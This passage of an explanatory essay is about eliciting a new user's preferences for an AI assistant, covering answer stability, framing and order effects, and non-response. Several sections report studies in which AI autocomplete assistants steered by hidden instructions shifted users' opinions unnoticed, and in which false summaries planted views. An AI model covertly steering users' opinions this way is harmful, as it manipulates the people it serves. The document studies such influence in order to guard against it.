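For most new users, recognition is the better place to start, which is another reason to offer a form and a few sample replies before any open question. Ines should also be able to answer "none of these", so that she doesn't have to choose an answer that doesn't fit.

The open question should come next, to catch exceptions that the list missed. It should be about something Ines can know. "When would you not want this?" is better than "Why do you prefer this?", because she can answer it by saying what she would endorse, without a theory about what caused her choice. If she has no answer, her choice from the list still counts.

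Ines's choice may also conflict with what she writes. Suppose she picks the bluntest reply and then adds "but please be kind about it". She might want bluntness only if it is kind, or she might just be saying what she thinks a decent person ought to say. The company could test this by correcting the same mistake twice, once bluntly and once gently, with the same facts, and asking which reply she would rather have received. If she picks the gentle one, she meant her comment, and the assistant should keep correcting her, but more gently.

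## Checking whether answers hold on another day

After Ines picks the gentler correction, the company still doesn't know whether she would pick it again on another day. Researchers measure response stability by asking a person the same question several times and dividing the number of times she gave her most frequent answer by the number of times they asked. Someone who gives one answer eight times out of ten has a stability of 80 per cent. With two options, the lowest possible score is 50 per cent. A sign-up screen can't measure stability because it asks only once, so every user would score 100 per cent.

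### The same patients in ten sessions

The most detailed measurements come from studies of kidney allocation. Researchers have proposed AI systems that help to allocate scarce kidneys according to people's moral preferences, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) notes that these proposals assume stable, well-defined preferences. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Participants read descriptions of two fictional patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

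In Study One, the patients differed in how much life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink, and their criminal record. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, ability to work afterwards, and weight. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested.

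In one easy pair from Study Two, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and the second only 10. The first also had an elderly dependant, would be able to work and was less overweight. Participants chose the first patient 99.7 per cent of the time. In a harder pair, one patient would gain 10 years, had waited longer and had an elderly dependant. The other would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but was obese. The choices split 53 to 47.

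In Study Two, stability was at least 99 per cent for each of the three uncontroversial pairs and between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent for the three controversial ones. Only one pair in Study One divided people enough to count as controversial, and its stability was 89.7 per cent. The paper's abstract says that answers to controversial cases changed about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, but the figures for individual pairs range only from 10 to 14 per cent. Individual participants' stability on the controversial pairs in Study Two ranged from 50 to 100 per cent, and only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair.

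Accidental choices don't explain the changes in people's answers, because people in Study Two were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2 per cent of the time. Haste doesn't seem to explain them either. On the evenly split pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that differed from their usual one, and 9.1 seconds over the others. Many differences between the patients weren't enough to make answers unstable, since answers on one pair that differed in all five features were still 99 per cent stable.

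The best explanation for the changed answers was that some decisions were close calls for the person making them. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then added up the weighted differences between the two patients. A sum near zero means the person gives both patients about the same priority. On the controversial pairs, people whose sums were further from zero were more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.54. Part of that correlation may be circular, because the weights were estimated partly from answers to the repeated pairs. But a later study, described below, avoided this problem and also found that people were less stable on pairs they considered difficult.

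### What 86 per cent means for a profile

Suppose the company asks Ines whether the assistant should mention small factual slips or let them pass. Suppose also that she gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, as people did on the controversial pairs, and that each occasion is independent of the others. Two of her answers agree if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76

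A profile that copies her sign-up answer will therefore match her next answer only about 76 per cent of the time. If the company knew her usual answer and predicted it every time, it would be right 86 per cent of the time, which is the best any fixed prediction could do.

| How often a person gives her usual answer | How often two answers agree | How often the usual answer wins at least two out of three |
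|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 86% | 76% | 95% |
| 80% | 68% | 90% |
| 70% | 58% | 78% |

If the company asked Ines three times and took the majority answer, it would find her usual answer 95 per cent of the time. It would match her next answer 82 per cent of the time, six percentage points more than if it asked her once.

The figure of 76 per cent assumes that all users are equally likely to give their usual answer. If half never changed their answer and the other half gave their usual one 72 per cent of the time, the average would still be 86 per cent, but two answers from the same user would agree 80 per cent of the time. The figure also assumes that a user's answers are independent, which they may not be. Ines might remember what she said last week and repeat it, which would make her look more settled than she is.

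The company also learns less from an unstable answer than the earlier calculations about choosing questions implied. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an answer with 86 per cent stability gives only 0.42 bits about what the person usually wants, instead of a full bit. Boerstler and colleagues point out that researchers learn most about where a person draws the line from difficult cases, which are also the ones people waver on.

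### Whether the whole pattern holds

Even if single answers vary, the way a person decides might stay the same. To check this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices in each session, then used the models to predict choices for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs on average. Models of two different people agreed on 73 per cent, but they had the advantage of being trained on all of each person's sessions.

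A person's session models will inevitably disagree somewhat, because 60 choices are too few to determine a model precisely. The researchers therefore simulated a person who always followed the same short list of rules, and that person's session models agreed on 89 per cent of the pairs. The figure for real people was 80 per cent, and the nine-point gap is the evidence that they changed how they decided. The gap may overstate this change, because the simulated person settled each case by the first feature on which the patients differed, and such a rule may be easier to recover from 60 choices than a real person's weighing of all five features.

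*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study with more people and eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions. They changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. The study estimated difficulty without using the repeated pairs. Session models also agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation with time was only −0.12, and the study lasted no more than two weeks.

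Keswani and colleagues then trained personal models to predict each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and session models were both unsteady than for those with both steady. In three of four tests on the unsteady group, a model trained on one session became less accurate as people made more choices after that session. A company that fits a profile in a user's first week might therefore serve its least settled users worse in the second week.

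None of these participants had to live with the result, as Ines would with her assistant. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test that is closer to her situation. Ten people compared pairs of AI replies to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same reply in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. This corresponds roughly to giving one's usual answer 80 per cent of the time in the table above. The match is inexact because participants could also say that the replies were about the same. When they had first called a reply "much better", they favoured it again 74 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for "slightly better". Ten people are too few to establish that difference, but it is what one would expect if weaker preferences are less stable.

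### General values over years

Surveys of general values, such as Schwartz's, cover much longer periods. Researchers usually report the correlation between people's answers to two surveys, which would be 1 if everyone kept the same place relative to others. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. For nine of Schwartz's values, the correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

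Most of the drop in these correlations had already happened after one year. If values hardly change in a year, the correlation of 0.53 between the first two surveys is low mainly because of measurement noise. Dividing the 12-year correlation by it gives a rough estimate of 0.83 for the stability of the values themselves (0.44 / 0.53). So people's values may be considerably steadier than their answers about them. The youngest generation in the study changed most, with a 12-year correlation of 0.34.

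*A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) found that a value's stability depends on how much it matters to the person. In the study, 2,875 Australians picked the most and least important value from each of 21 sets of five, then repeated the survey two years later. The average correlation between the two surveys was 0.55. Among people who rated a value at about the 80th percentile of importance, it averaged 0.77. For power through money and possessions, it was 0.92 at the 80th percentile and 0.25 at the 20th. Kindness and security didn't follow this pattern, perhaps because nearly everyone feels obliged to endorse them. Face, the concern for public image, was the least stable value, at 0.42. A company that stores life values has good reason to keep only those at the top of a user's list.

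These correlations can be compared only roughly with the kidney results. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, answers that agree 76 to 80 per cent of the time have a correlation of about 0.52 to 0.60. By that conversion, hard choices between patients were about as unstable over two weeks as general values were over one to three years. The underlying difference may be smaller, because a value score usually combines several answers and so contains less noise than a single choice. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* describes the evidence on adults as scarce and largely inconclusive, and according to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most studies that followed the same people covered three years or less.

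### Wishes for AI after two years

People's general wishes for AI also seem to last. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-invited the 1,500 PRISM participants in September 2025, about 22 months after the participants had first described how an AI system should behave. Of these, 530 people from 52 countries returned, mainly to compare personalised models. In the meantime, the share of them who used language models every day had risen from 5 to 32 per cent, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19 to 2 per cent.

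The researchers showed participants what they had written in 2023 and asked whether it still represented their preferences. Ninety-two per cent agreed or strongly agreed that it did. Participants could then edit the text, and 47 per cent did. Some only tidied the wording, while others softened or dropped a rule, or made it depend on the situation. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42 to 50 per cent of participants.

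Kirk and colleagues describe the edits as small, averaging 121 characters among people who made any. But the original statements averaged only 40 words, so 121 characters could be half of a typical one. It was also easy for people to agree with their old answer because it was on the screen, and the choice blindness experiments suggest that people readily accept what is recorded as their answer. A stricter test would have had people write a new statement before seeing the old one.

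The same participants were much less consistent about particular conversations. After talking to four models, they rated and ranked them in the same sitting, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69 per cent of the time. Someone whose preference for truthful, polite answers lasts two years can therefore still be unsure which of four conversations she liked best.

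### Noise, indecision and real change

If Ines gives a different answer a week later, the difference may be noise because she misread the question or was tired. She may be undecided because both options appeal to her about equally. Or she may have changed her mind, perhaps because the assistant's corrections turned out to be useful. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow real changes and ignore arbitrary ones, but they couldn't reliably distinguish the two using only people's choices. Some of their participants came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, which could mean that they were getting tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them.

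A week after sign-up, a company could repeat two questions in the same words, with the options reordered and the old answers hidden. One should be a question that Ines is likely to find easy, such as whether she wants to hear about a mistake that would cost her a lot of money. The other should be a close call that affects many conversations, such as whether to mention small slips. Participants in the kidney study almost never changed their minds on the easy pairs, so if Ines reverses her answer to the easy question, she probably wasn't paying attention on one of the two days, and the company should be wary of her other answers too. Before relying on this, the company would have to check with a group of users that the question is easy.

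If Ines changes only the harder answer, the company can check whether she is undecided by asking how strongly she prefers her answer and offering "either is fine" and "it depends" as replies. Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time without changing how she decides. If Ines is indifferent about small slips, the company can choose for her and stop asking. If she says it depends, the company should ask what it depends on. She may want slips corrected in a report but not in a chat about her holiday. In that case, both of her answers were right, and her profile was missing a condition.

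To test for real change, the company needs a third answer. Suppose Ines first wants small slips mentioned, and then says twice that the assistant should let them pass. A person who hasn't changed, and who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time, would give one answer followed by two of the other about 12 per cent of the time:

0.86 × 0.14² + 0.14 × 0.86² = 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12

So the pattern doesn't prove that she has changed her mind. But most of that 12 per cent comes from the second term, in which the sign-up answer was the unusual one. The company should therefore follow her later answers whether she has changed her mind or was untypical on her first day. To find out which happened, it can show her both answers with their dates and ask which she wants to keep, but only after she has answered again, so that the old answer doesn't influence the new one.

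Simply collecting more answers is a weaker solution. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's preferences repeatedly over time to capture deeply held views rather than passing judgements. Pooling answers would reduce noise, but if every answer counted equally, Ines's ten old answers would outweigh her five new ones long after she had changed her mind.

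Repeating every question would also tire users, which the company was trying to avoid. Boerstler and colleagues consider a single survey adequate when a stability of 80 to 90 per cent is good enough, or when there is good reason to expect clear preferences. The company can ask Ines about emoji once. But if she says the assistant should keep quiet about risks to her health unless she asks, the company should check again on another day before relying on her answer.

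## Measuring how the asking changes the answer

If Ines gives the same answer every week, her response stability is 100 per cent, but her answer may still depend on how the company asks. She may pick "only when it affects what I am working on" because it is always at the top of the list. Repeating the question in the same form can't reveal this, so the company has to vary the form and see whether the answers change.

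### Preferences formed while answering

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that two reasonable ways of asking about the same thing can produce opposite answers. They showed students pairs of gambles that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer gamble offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, and the riskier one offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Students often chose the safer gamble but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the riskier gamble higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

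The usual explanation is that people asked to name a price start from the amount they could win, since both are amounts of money, and adjust too little for the odds. When they choose between gambles, they pay more attention to the odds. If the students had been reporting a ranking they already had, both questions should have revealed the same one. Slovic concluded that people often construct their preferences while they answer. Chen and colleagues cite his work to explain why people's priorities on the PRISM sliders needn't match their ratings of particular replies, since the two tasks lead people to think about different things.

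Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec went further in 2003 by using a plainly irrelevant starting point. They had 55 business students write down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although their prices were arbitrary, the students ranked similar products sensibly. Nearly all offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Drew Fudenberg and two colleagues found much weaker anchoring in similar experiments in 2012.

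Ines is in a similar position if she has to set the assistant's bluntness on a slider from 0 to 100. She has no natural unit for bluntness, so she may choose a number near where the slider starts. But she may know that she wants blunter comments on her reports than on her letters to her sister. If bluntness works like the prices, the company should trust her comparisons more than her numbers.

Even whether people see something as a benefit or a burden can depend on how they are asked. In a later experiment, the same three researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would come if he paid them. The first group was then more willing to attend for free. New users could likewise see the same behavior as a benefit when asked "Would you like help catching mistakes?" and as a burden when asked "May I contradict you?"

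### Lists, order and the question itself

A company can get more people to choose an option just by listing it. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list, 61.5 per cent picked it. When people had to answer in their own words, only 4.6 per cent said anything like it. Neither figure is obviously the true one. The list may have reminded people of something they cared about but took for granted, or it may have offered an attractive phrase to people who had given the matter little thought.

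The other options on the list also affect the answer. Marketing researchers have found that people favour a product more when it lies between two extremes. The company might let Ines choose to hear about every factual mistake, only those that affect her work, or none unless she asks. The second option looks moderate. If the company replaced the last option with one that covered both factual mistakes and her grammar in casual chat, hearing only about factual mistakes, but all of them, would look moderate instead.

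The order of the options can also change which values people choose. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported in 1987 that Americans who picked the most desirable qualities in a child from a printed card tended to favour those near the top. The effect was stronger among people with less education. A likely reason is that people stop reading once they find an acceptable answer. Accepting a preselected answer takes even less effort, and if Ines leaves it alone, the company can't tell whether she agreed with it or never looked at it.

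By contrast, a joint test on data from the PRISM survey found no statistically significant effect of a statement's position on its rating. The survey's software shuffled the statements about what matters in an AI system's replies, so Chen and colleagues could compare the ratings a statement received in different positions. The largest difference from the first position was 1.42 points out of 100, with a standard error of 0.65. That difference would be barely significant on its own, but it was the largest of seven comparisons.

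This is reassuring about sliders, where people can rate every statement highly. It is weaker evidence about lists from which people pick one answer. Even on sliders, a point or so could matter to a company that used only the top-ranked quality, because helpfulness and factuality averaged less than one point apart. The 1.42 is also a difference between averages, which would hide people whose ratings moved in opposite directions.

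Asking people a question can change what they do later. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman published an experiment in which people predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting for a cancer charity. About 48 per cent said they would. When someone from the charity rang a few days later, 31 per cent of all those who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4 per cent of people who had not. People had overestimated their willingness to help, but making the prediction also made them more likely to agree. A 2016 meta-analysis of 116 such tests found a much smaller average effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

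If Ines says she welcomes correction, she may then put up with more of it because she said so. Her later ratings would seem to confirm her answer, even though the question had helped to produce them. To detect this, the company could skip the question for a random group of new users, correct them in the same way as those who were asked, and compare the two groups' ratings. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with everyday decisions, people who had answered questions about their preferences then checked the assistant's replies less carefully, so the company has reason to watch for that effect too.

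### Suggested words

Interviewers often help people answer by giving examples, and an assistant could do this by offering to finish a user's sentence. When Ines types "When I'm wrong, please", it might suggest "point it out gently, and only if it matters". No experiment has isolated the effect of examples in an interview about values, but experiments with writing assistants have tested something similar.

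In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. For half of them, hidden instructions steered the suggestions towards the view that social media is good, and for the other half towards the view that it is bad. Participants could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for a new one or ignore it.

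Judges who rated the posts sentence by sentence found that people who wrote with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for its side. The effect was larger among people who finished quickly, so convenience explains part of it. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences leaned towards the assistant's view. In a survey afterwards, taken without the assistant, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The unfavourable assistant shifted answers by a similar amount in the other direction.

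Most participants didn't notice the assistant's influence. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, more than half called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about a fifth thought it had influenced their argument. The influence showed from the first sentence rather than building up as it would with gradual persuasion. Jakesch and colleagues suspect that the suggestions interrupted people's own thinking and that people then partly inferred their opinions from what they had written, but they say they can't establish the mechanism.

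The assistant was far more one-sided than a company's interviewer should be, people were surveyed soon after writing, and GPT-3 is long outdated. A follow-up has settled some of these doubts, but not how long the effect lasts. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so the effect isn't confined to a question on which few people have firm opinions. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments did, and that warning people about the bias, before or after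 they wrote, didn't prevent the shift.

### A wrong summary

At the end of an interview, the assistant may summarise what Ines has said. If the summary is wrong, she may accept it, as people in choice blindness experiments often do, and may even come to believe it.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 140 people at a Swedish university, then repeated the experiment with 232 more. Participants used a tablet to rate their agreement with 12 political proposals, such as free homework help for all pupils, from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each proposal and said where they stood, while the other half also explained why. Everyone could change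 their answers. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

Participants accepted about half the altered answers. In the two experiments, 73 and 67 per cent of the accepted answers were on the false side of the scale a few minutes later, and 41 and 47 per cent still were after a week. Of the answers that the tablet had not altered, 12 and 17 per cent had changed sides after a week.

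These figures exaggerate the effect somewhat, because people were more likely to accept a reversal when their original opinion was weak, and weak opinions may reverse anyway. A fairer comparison includes all the altered answers, even those people corrected, because the tablet picked at random which answers to alter. By that comparison, the alteration moved answers by about 12 or 13 points within minutes, and by 5 and 7 points after a week.

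In the two experiments combined, people who had explained an accepted answer shifted by about 30 points, compared with 20 for people who had only read the answer out. A week later, the shifts were about 20 and 10 points. This fits the idea that people talk themselves into a position. However, those who had to give reasons also corrected more of the altered answers, so the answers they still accepted may have been the ones they cared least about. When Strandberg and colleagues included corrected answers, giving reasons made no statistically significant difference to the shift.

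An assistant's mistake will usually be subtler than a full reversal. Ines might overlook it more easily, but accepting it would also change her view less. The experiment is still a good reason to have her check a summary before anyone asks about her reasons. An assistant that says "You prefer gentle corrections. Why is that important to you?" is asking her to argue for something she may never have said.

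Summaries can help as well. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (May 2026), Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi had 30 people in their twenties rate 300 photographs, then answer 35 questions about their taste from an interviewer based on Claude. The interviewer ended each of three parts with a summary. Afterwards, participants were asked whether they understood their own taste more clearly and could reflect on the reasons for their ratings, and their agreement averaged in the high sixes out of seven.

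This may be real insight, or just the pleasure of hearing a neat description of oneself. Every participant was interviewed, and the question was about the whole experiment, so rating 300 photographs might have produced the same feeling. More than two weeks later, participants rated 45 of the photographs again, and their new ratings were further from the old ones than the system's predictions had been. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether the interview changed their taste or whether ratings just vary that much. Abe and colleagues warn that recording people's taste this way could oversimplify it, fix it in place or give them a distorted picture of themselves.

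### A split test

A company can measure some of these effects directly by showing different versions of a question to randomly chosen users. In an invented example, 500 new users see "only when it affects what I am working on" at the top of the list, and 62 per cent choose it. Another 500 see it at the bottom, and 50 per cent choose it. The difference is 12 points, with a standard error of

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 500 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 500) = 0.031

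The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 6 to 18 points. With only 50 users per version, it would run from about −7 to 31, so the company would have learned very little.

Order decides the answer for at least 12 per cent of users, and the share could be much larger. Some people, a share f, choose the option only when it comes first. Others, a share l, may choose it only when it comes last, perhaps because they remember best what they read most recently. The two groups offset each other in the overall figures, so the test measures f − l, while the share whose answer depends on order is f + l. These are equal only if l is zero. Each row of the table describes a population that would produce exactly 62 and 50 per cent.

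| Choose it in either position | Only when first (f) | Only when last (l) | Never | Answer depends on order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 0% | 38% | 12% |
| 40% | 22% | 10% | 28% | 32% |
| 12% | 50% | 38% | 0% | 88% |

The last row is far-fetched, but the test can't exclude it, so the true difference is a lower bound on the share of users whose answer depends on order. The company's best estimate of that minimum is 12 per cent, but because this is only an estimate, the cautious conclusion is that order matters for at least about 6 per cent. A difference of zero wouldn't show that order affects no one, and neither does the small shift in the PRISM ratings. By the same reasoning, the ten-point difference in Jakesch and colleagues' survey suggests that the answer depended on the assistant for at least a tenth of the people who used it.

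To narrow the range, the company could ask the same people twice, a week apart, reversing the order the second time. Some people would change their answers anyway, so the company would also need a group that sees the same order both times. If 35 per cent change their answers when the order is reversed and 24 per cent do when it isn't, the extra 11 points are a sign of the effect of order.

Shuffling the options for every user makes the company's statistics fairer, but it doesn't help Ines, who sees only one order. Of the 62 per cent who chose the option when it was listed first, at most 50 in every 62 would also have chosen it when it was listed last. So in that version, at least 12 of every 62 profiles that record this option, or 19 per cent, hold an answer that depended on the layout. The company should store the order with the answer, and ask again in a different order before relying on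 the answer for anything important.

### When putting a value into words changes it

The philosopher Charles Taylor gives a reason to think that people often form an answer partly by putting it into words, so the influences described so far don't always contaminate an answer that was already there. In "What Is Human Agency?" (1977), he points out that people judge their own desires. Someone may long to get even with a rival and despise the longing as petty. We need words like "petty", "generous" and "cowardly" to make such judgements, and what we are trying to express is often vague until we find the right one. Taylor writes that putting it into words "does not leave its object unchanged".

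Suppose an interviewer asks Ines about a time when a correction went well. She remembers a manager who corrected her in front of a client, and a colleague who took her aside afterwards and told her the same thing. Until now she had thought of herself as someone who likes bluntness. Now she says she doesn't mind how blunt people are, as long as they don't humiliate her. She starts to see other episodes the same way, and takes more care when she corrects her own trainees. The question has changed what she values, or at least made it more definite. It would be odd to call this a measurement error, because she had no finished value beforehand that a better question could have revealed.

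A sceptic could reply that Ines had always hated humiliation and the interviewer only helped her notice. In a single case, it may be impossible to tell whether the interviewer revealed a value or changed it. But if Taylor is even partly right, a company has to decide which questions will help people and which will push them, and it can't escape that responsibility by looking for a perfectly neutral question.

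Taylor thinks some wordings are better than others. A description of what matters to us can distort it, flatter us or leave something out, and we can come to see that it did. In Taylor's terms, the chatbot's questions were helping the participant in the abortion interview to articulate a value, but the "Religious Adherence" card then replaced her words. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) raises the related worry that AI systems may present existing social arrangements as inevitable and so discourage people from imagining how they might change them.

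Not all talk that changes a person's mind counts as articulation in Taylor's sense, either. Strandberg and colleagues' participants also found reasons and changed their views, but they were giving reasons for an opinion they didn't hold. They would presumably have stopped if someone had told them that the tablet had changed their answers.

### Telling acceptable influence from error

The company needs a way to tell the humiliation story from the effect of a list. Ines's agreement with the result isn't enough, because people also agreed with the reversed answers. *Reactive Writers*, a 2026 study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, reports that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already selected the ideas they could consider. Someone can therefore sincerely endorse every sentence of a text that they would have written differently without the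 suggestions. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, but the same reasoning applies to any interviewer that picks the examples.

An opinion that lasts isn't necessarily genuine either, since some of the false opinions lasted at least a week. People seem to need to know about an influence to consent to it, but the failed warnings suggest that knowing doesn't protect them. Asking Ines whether she thought the same before the interview won't settle whether the interview changed her view. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end what they had believed before the task, and even those answers leaned slightly towards the assistant's side.

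A better test is to show Ines the answers she didn't give, each with the best short case for it and a sample reply, and ask whether she wants to keep hers. This directly addresses the problem of a selected set. The test can still bias her answer, because someone has to write and order the alternatives, and she may keep her first answer just to be consistent. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for people's opinions before the writing task for a similar reason.

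The company can test whether this second look works. In the invented split test, 62 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of the other chose the option. Suppose both groups then see all the alternatives in a new random order and choose again. If the figures move to 57 and 55 per cent, the second look has removed most of the measurable effect of order. If they stay at 62 and 50, people are only repeating themselves, and their endorsement means little. The company could run the same test on two interviewers that use different examples. None of the experiments on writing assistants or false summaries included this step, so its value is unknown.

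Another possible mark is whether Ines would accept the cause of her answer as a reason for it. Remembering how her manager humiliated her is a reason to want tactful corrections, but seeing that option at the top of the list is not. The company could tell her that people choose this option more often when it comes first, and ask if she wants to reconsider. The disclosure was useful if she changes her answer, but the company learns less if she keeps it, because people rarely believe that such things affect them. Nearly all the shoppers in the stocking study denied that position had mattered.

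These checks take time, so the company should keep them for answers that will affect serious conversations. For other answers, it can shuffle the options, preselect none and let Ines change her mind. For a serious question, such as whether the assistant should stay silent about risks to her health, the company should let her write her own answer before it suggests any wording. It can then show her the alternatives and keep her first answer next to her final one, so that she can see what changed during the conversation.

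## Finding the users who cannot say, and what they get by default

Ines can write her own answer because she has a view, can put it into words and doesn't mind giving it to the company. Other new users leave the box empty, tick "don't know" or type something uninformative. They all get the same default, though they may have little in common.

### Why an answer is missing

Some people have no settled view. A man who has never used an assistant may not know how he wants one to correct him, though a month of use could be enough for him to find out. More time may not help someone whose values conflict. A woman who wants both honesty and kindness can't say which should take priority when she imagines showing the assistant her poems. Other people have a value but can't put it into words, and would recognise a tactful correction only when they saw one.

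The language or design of a question can stop people from answering even when their values are clear. A blind user may give up on a slider that his screen reader can't operate. A woman who has just moved to Leeds from Eritrea may know how frank an adviser ought to be but not understand an English question about "tone". A translation would help her, but not someone with dementia who loses track of a long question, or someone with aphasia (a loss of language that often follows a stroke) who knows what she wants to say but can't find the words. People with cognitive disabilities may need a simpler question, or somebody to help them answer it.

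Finally, some people could answer but choose not to. A user who distrusts the company may not want it to know that she is religious, and if it presses her, she will trust it less. A user with no interest in the questions just wants help with an email, and the company should let him skip them.

The table lists signs a company might look for. These are educated guesses, and the company would have to check them by talking to some of the users who show them.

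| Reason | What the company might see | What it could mistake this for |
|---|---|---|
| No settled view | "Don't know", or the neutral middle option | Lack of interest |
| Conflicting values | A long pause, "it depends", or answers that contradict each other | Carelessness |
| A value without words for it | An empty text box but firm choices between examples, or a copied phrase | No settled view |
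| Trouble with the language or form | Long questions skipped, or a form abandoned halfway | Lack of interest |
| Cognitive disability | "Yes" to every suggestion, or answers that change with the wording | Agreement |
| Distrust | Answers about length and tone, but none about religion, politics or health | No settled view |
| Lack of interest | Everything skipped within seconds, or the same rating for every item | Equal regard for everything |

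Copied sample text is easy to miss because it looks like an answer. If 300 users type "be direct but kind" and those words were the sample text in the box, the company has learned little about most of them. Counting word-for-word matches will find the copied phrases, but it won't show which users copied the words because they couldn't think of anything better and which did so because the words were exactly right.

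### Traces of non-response in PRISM

The 37 PRISM participants who gave all seven qualities the same rating made up about 2.5 per cent of the 1,500 who took the survey. Some may have been rushing, while others may have meant to put every slider at the far end, and the count doesn't distinguish between them. Even sincere identical ratings contain no ranking, so Chen and colleagues had to exclude 33 of the 1,396 participants in their sample from every analysis that used relative priorities.

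When PRISM participants rated an answer after a conversation, they could also mark a quality as "not applicable". In conversations on a subject of their own choice, they did this 21 per cent of the time when asked whether the answer reflected their values, and 19 per cent when asked whether it covered several viewpoints. Chen and colleagues treated these replies as missing data, but many of them were probably correct. A question about how long to boil an egg, for example, doesn't involve the user's values. The 21 per cent therefore suggests that an assistant that asked about values after every conversation would get many blanks for good reasons. It doesn't show how many people can't state their values.

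Neither figure shows how many people would give no answer on a sign-up screen. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note, and researchers had paid them to answer. People who couldn't read the questions, or who didn't trust researchers with their opinions, were unlikely to take part, so 2.5 per cent is probably far too low for the general public.

### Who says "don't know"

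Political surveys provide better evidence because they have recorded "don't know" answers for decades. An open question about politics is in one sense like an empty text box, and a fair number of people give no substantive answer. Over sixty years, about 11 per cent of Americans' answers about the most important problem were "don't know" or "no opinion", according to a London School of Economics (LSE) blog post (2023). That is almost as many as named health care, civil rights and social welfare combined.

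Laurison (2015), in *The willingness to state an opinion*, studied who answers "don't know" to political questions in two large American surveys that ran from the 1970s to 2008. In one survey, people in the lowest income group gave this answer 54 per cent more often than a well-off comparison group, after he adjusted for education and other characteristics. In the other, he could also adjust for vocabulary and for how well the interviewer thought the person had understood the questions. There, people at the top of the income range gave only 13 per cent fewer "don't know" answers than people at the bottom. Skill with words may explain part of the gap between the two figures, but the surveys also differ in other ways.

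Laurison doubts that political questions are simply harder. In one survey, 0.23 per cent of people said they didn't know where to place human nature on a seven-point scale from good to corrupt, but 4.25 per cent said they didn't know where to place their own politics on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. His explanation comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people with less money and status feel less entitled to hold political opinions. Laurison didn't measure that feeling but inferred it from the income gap that remained after he allowed for other explanations, so something else he didn't measure could be responsible for the gap.

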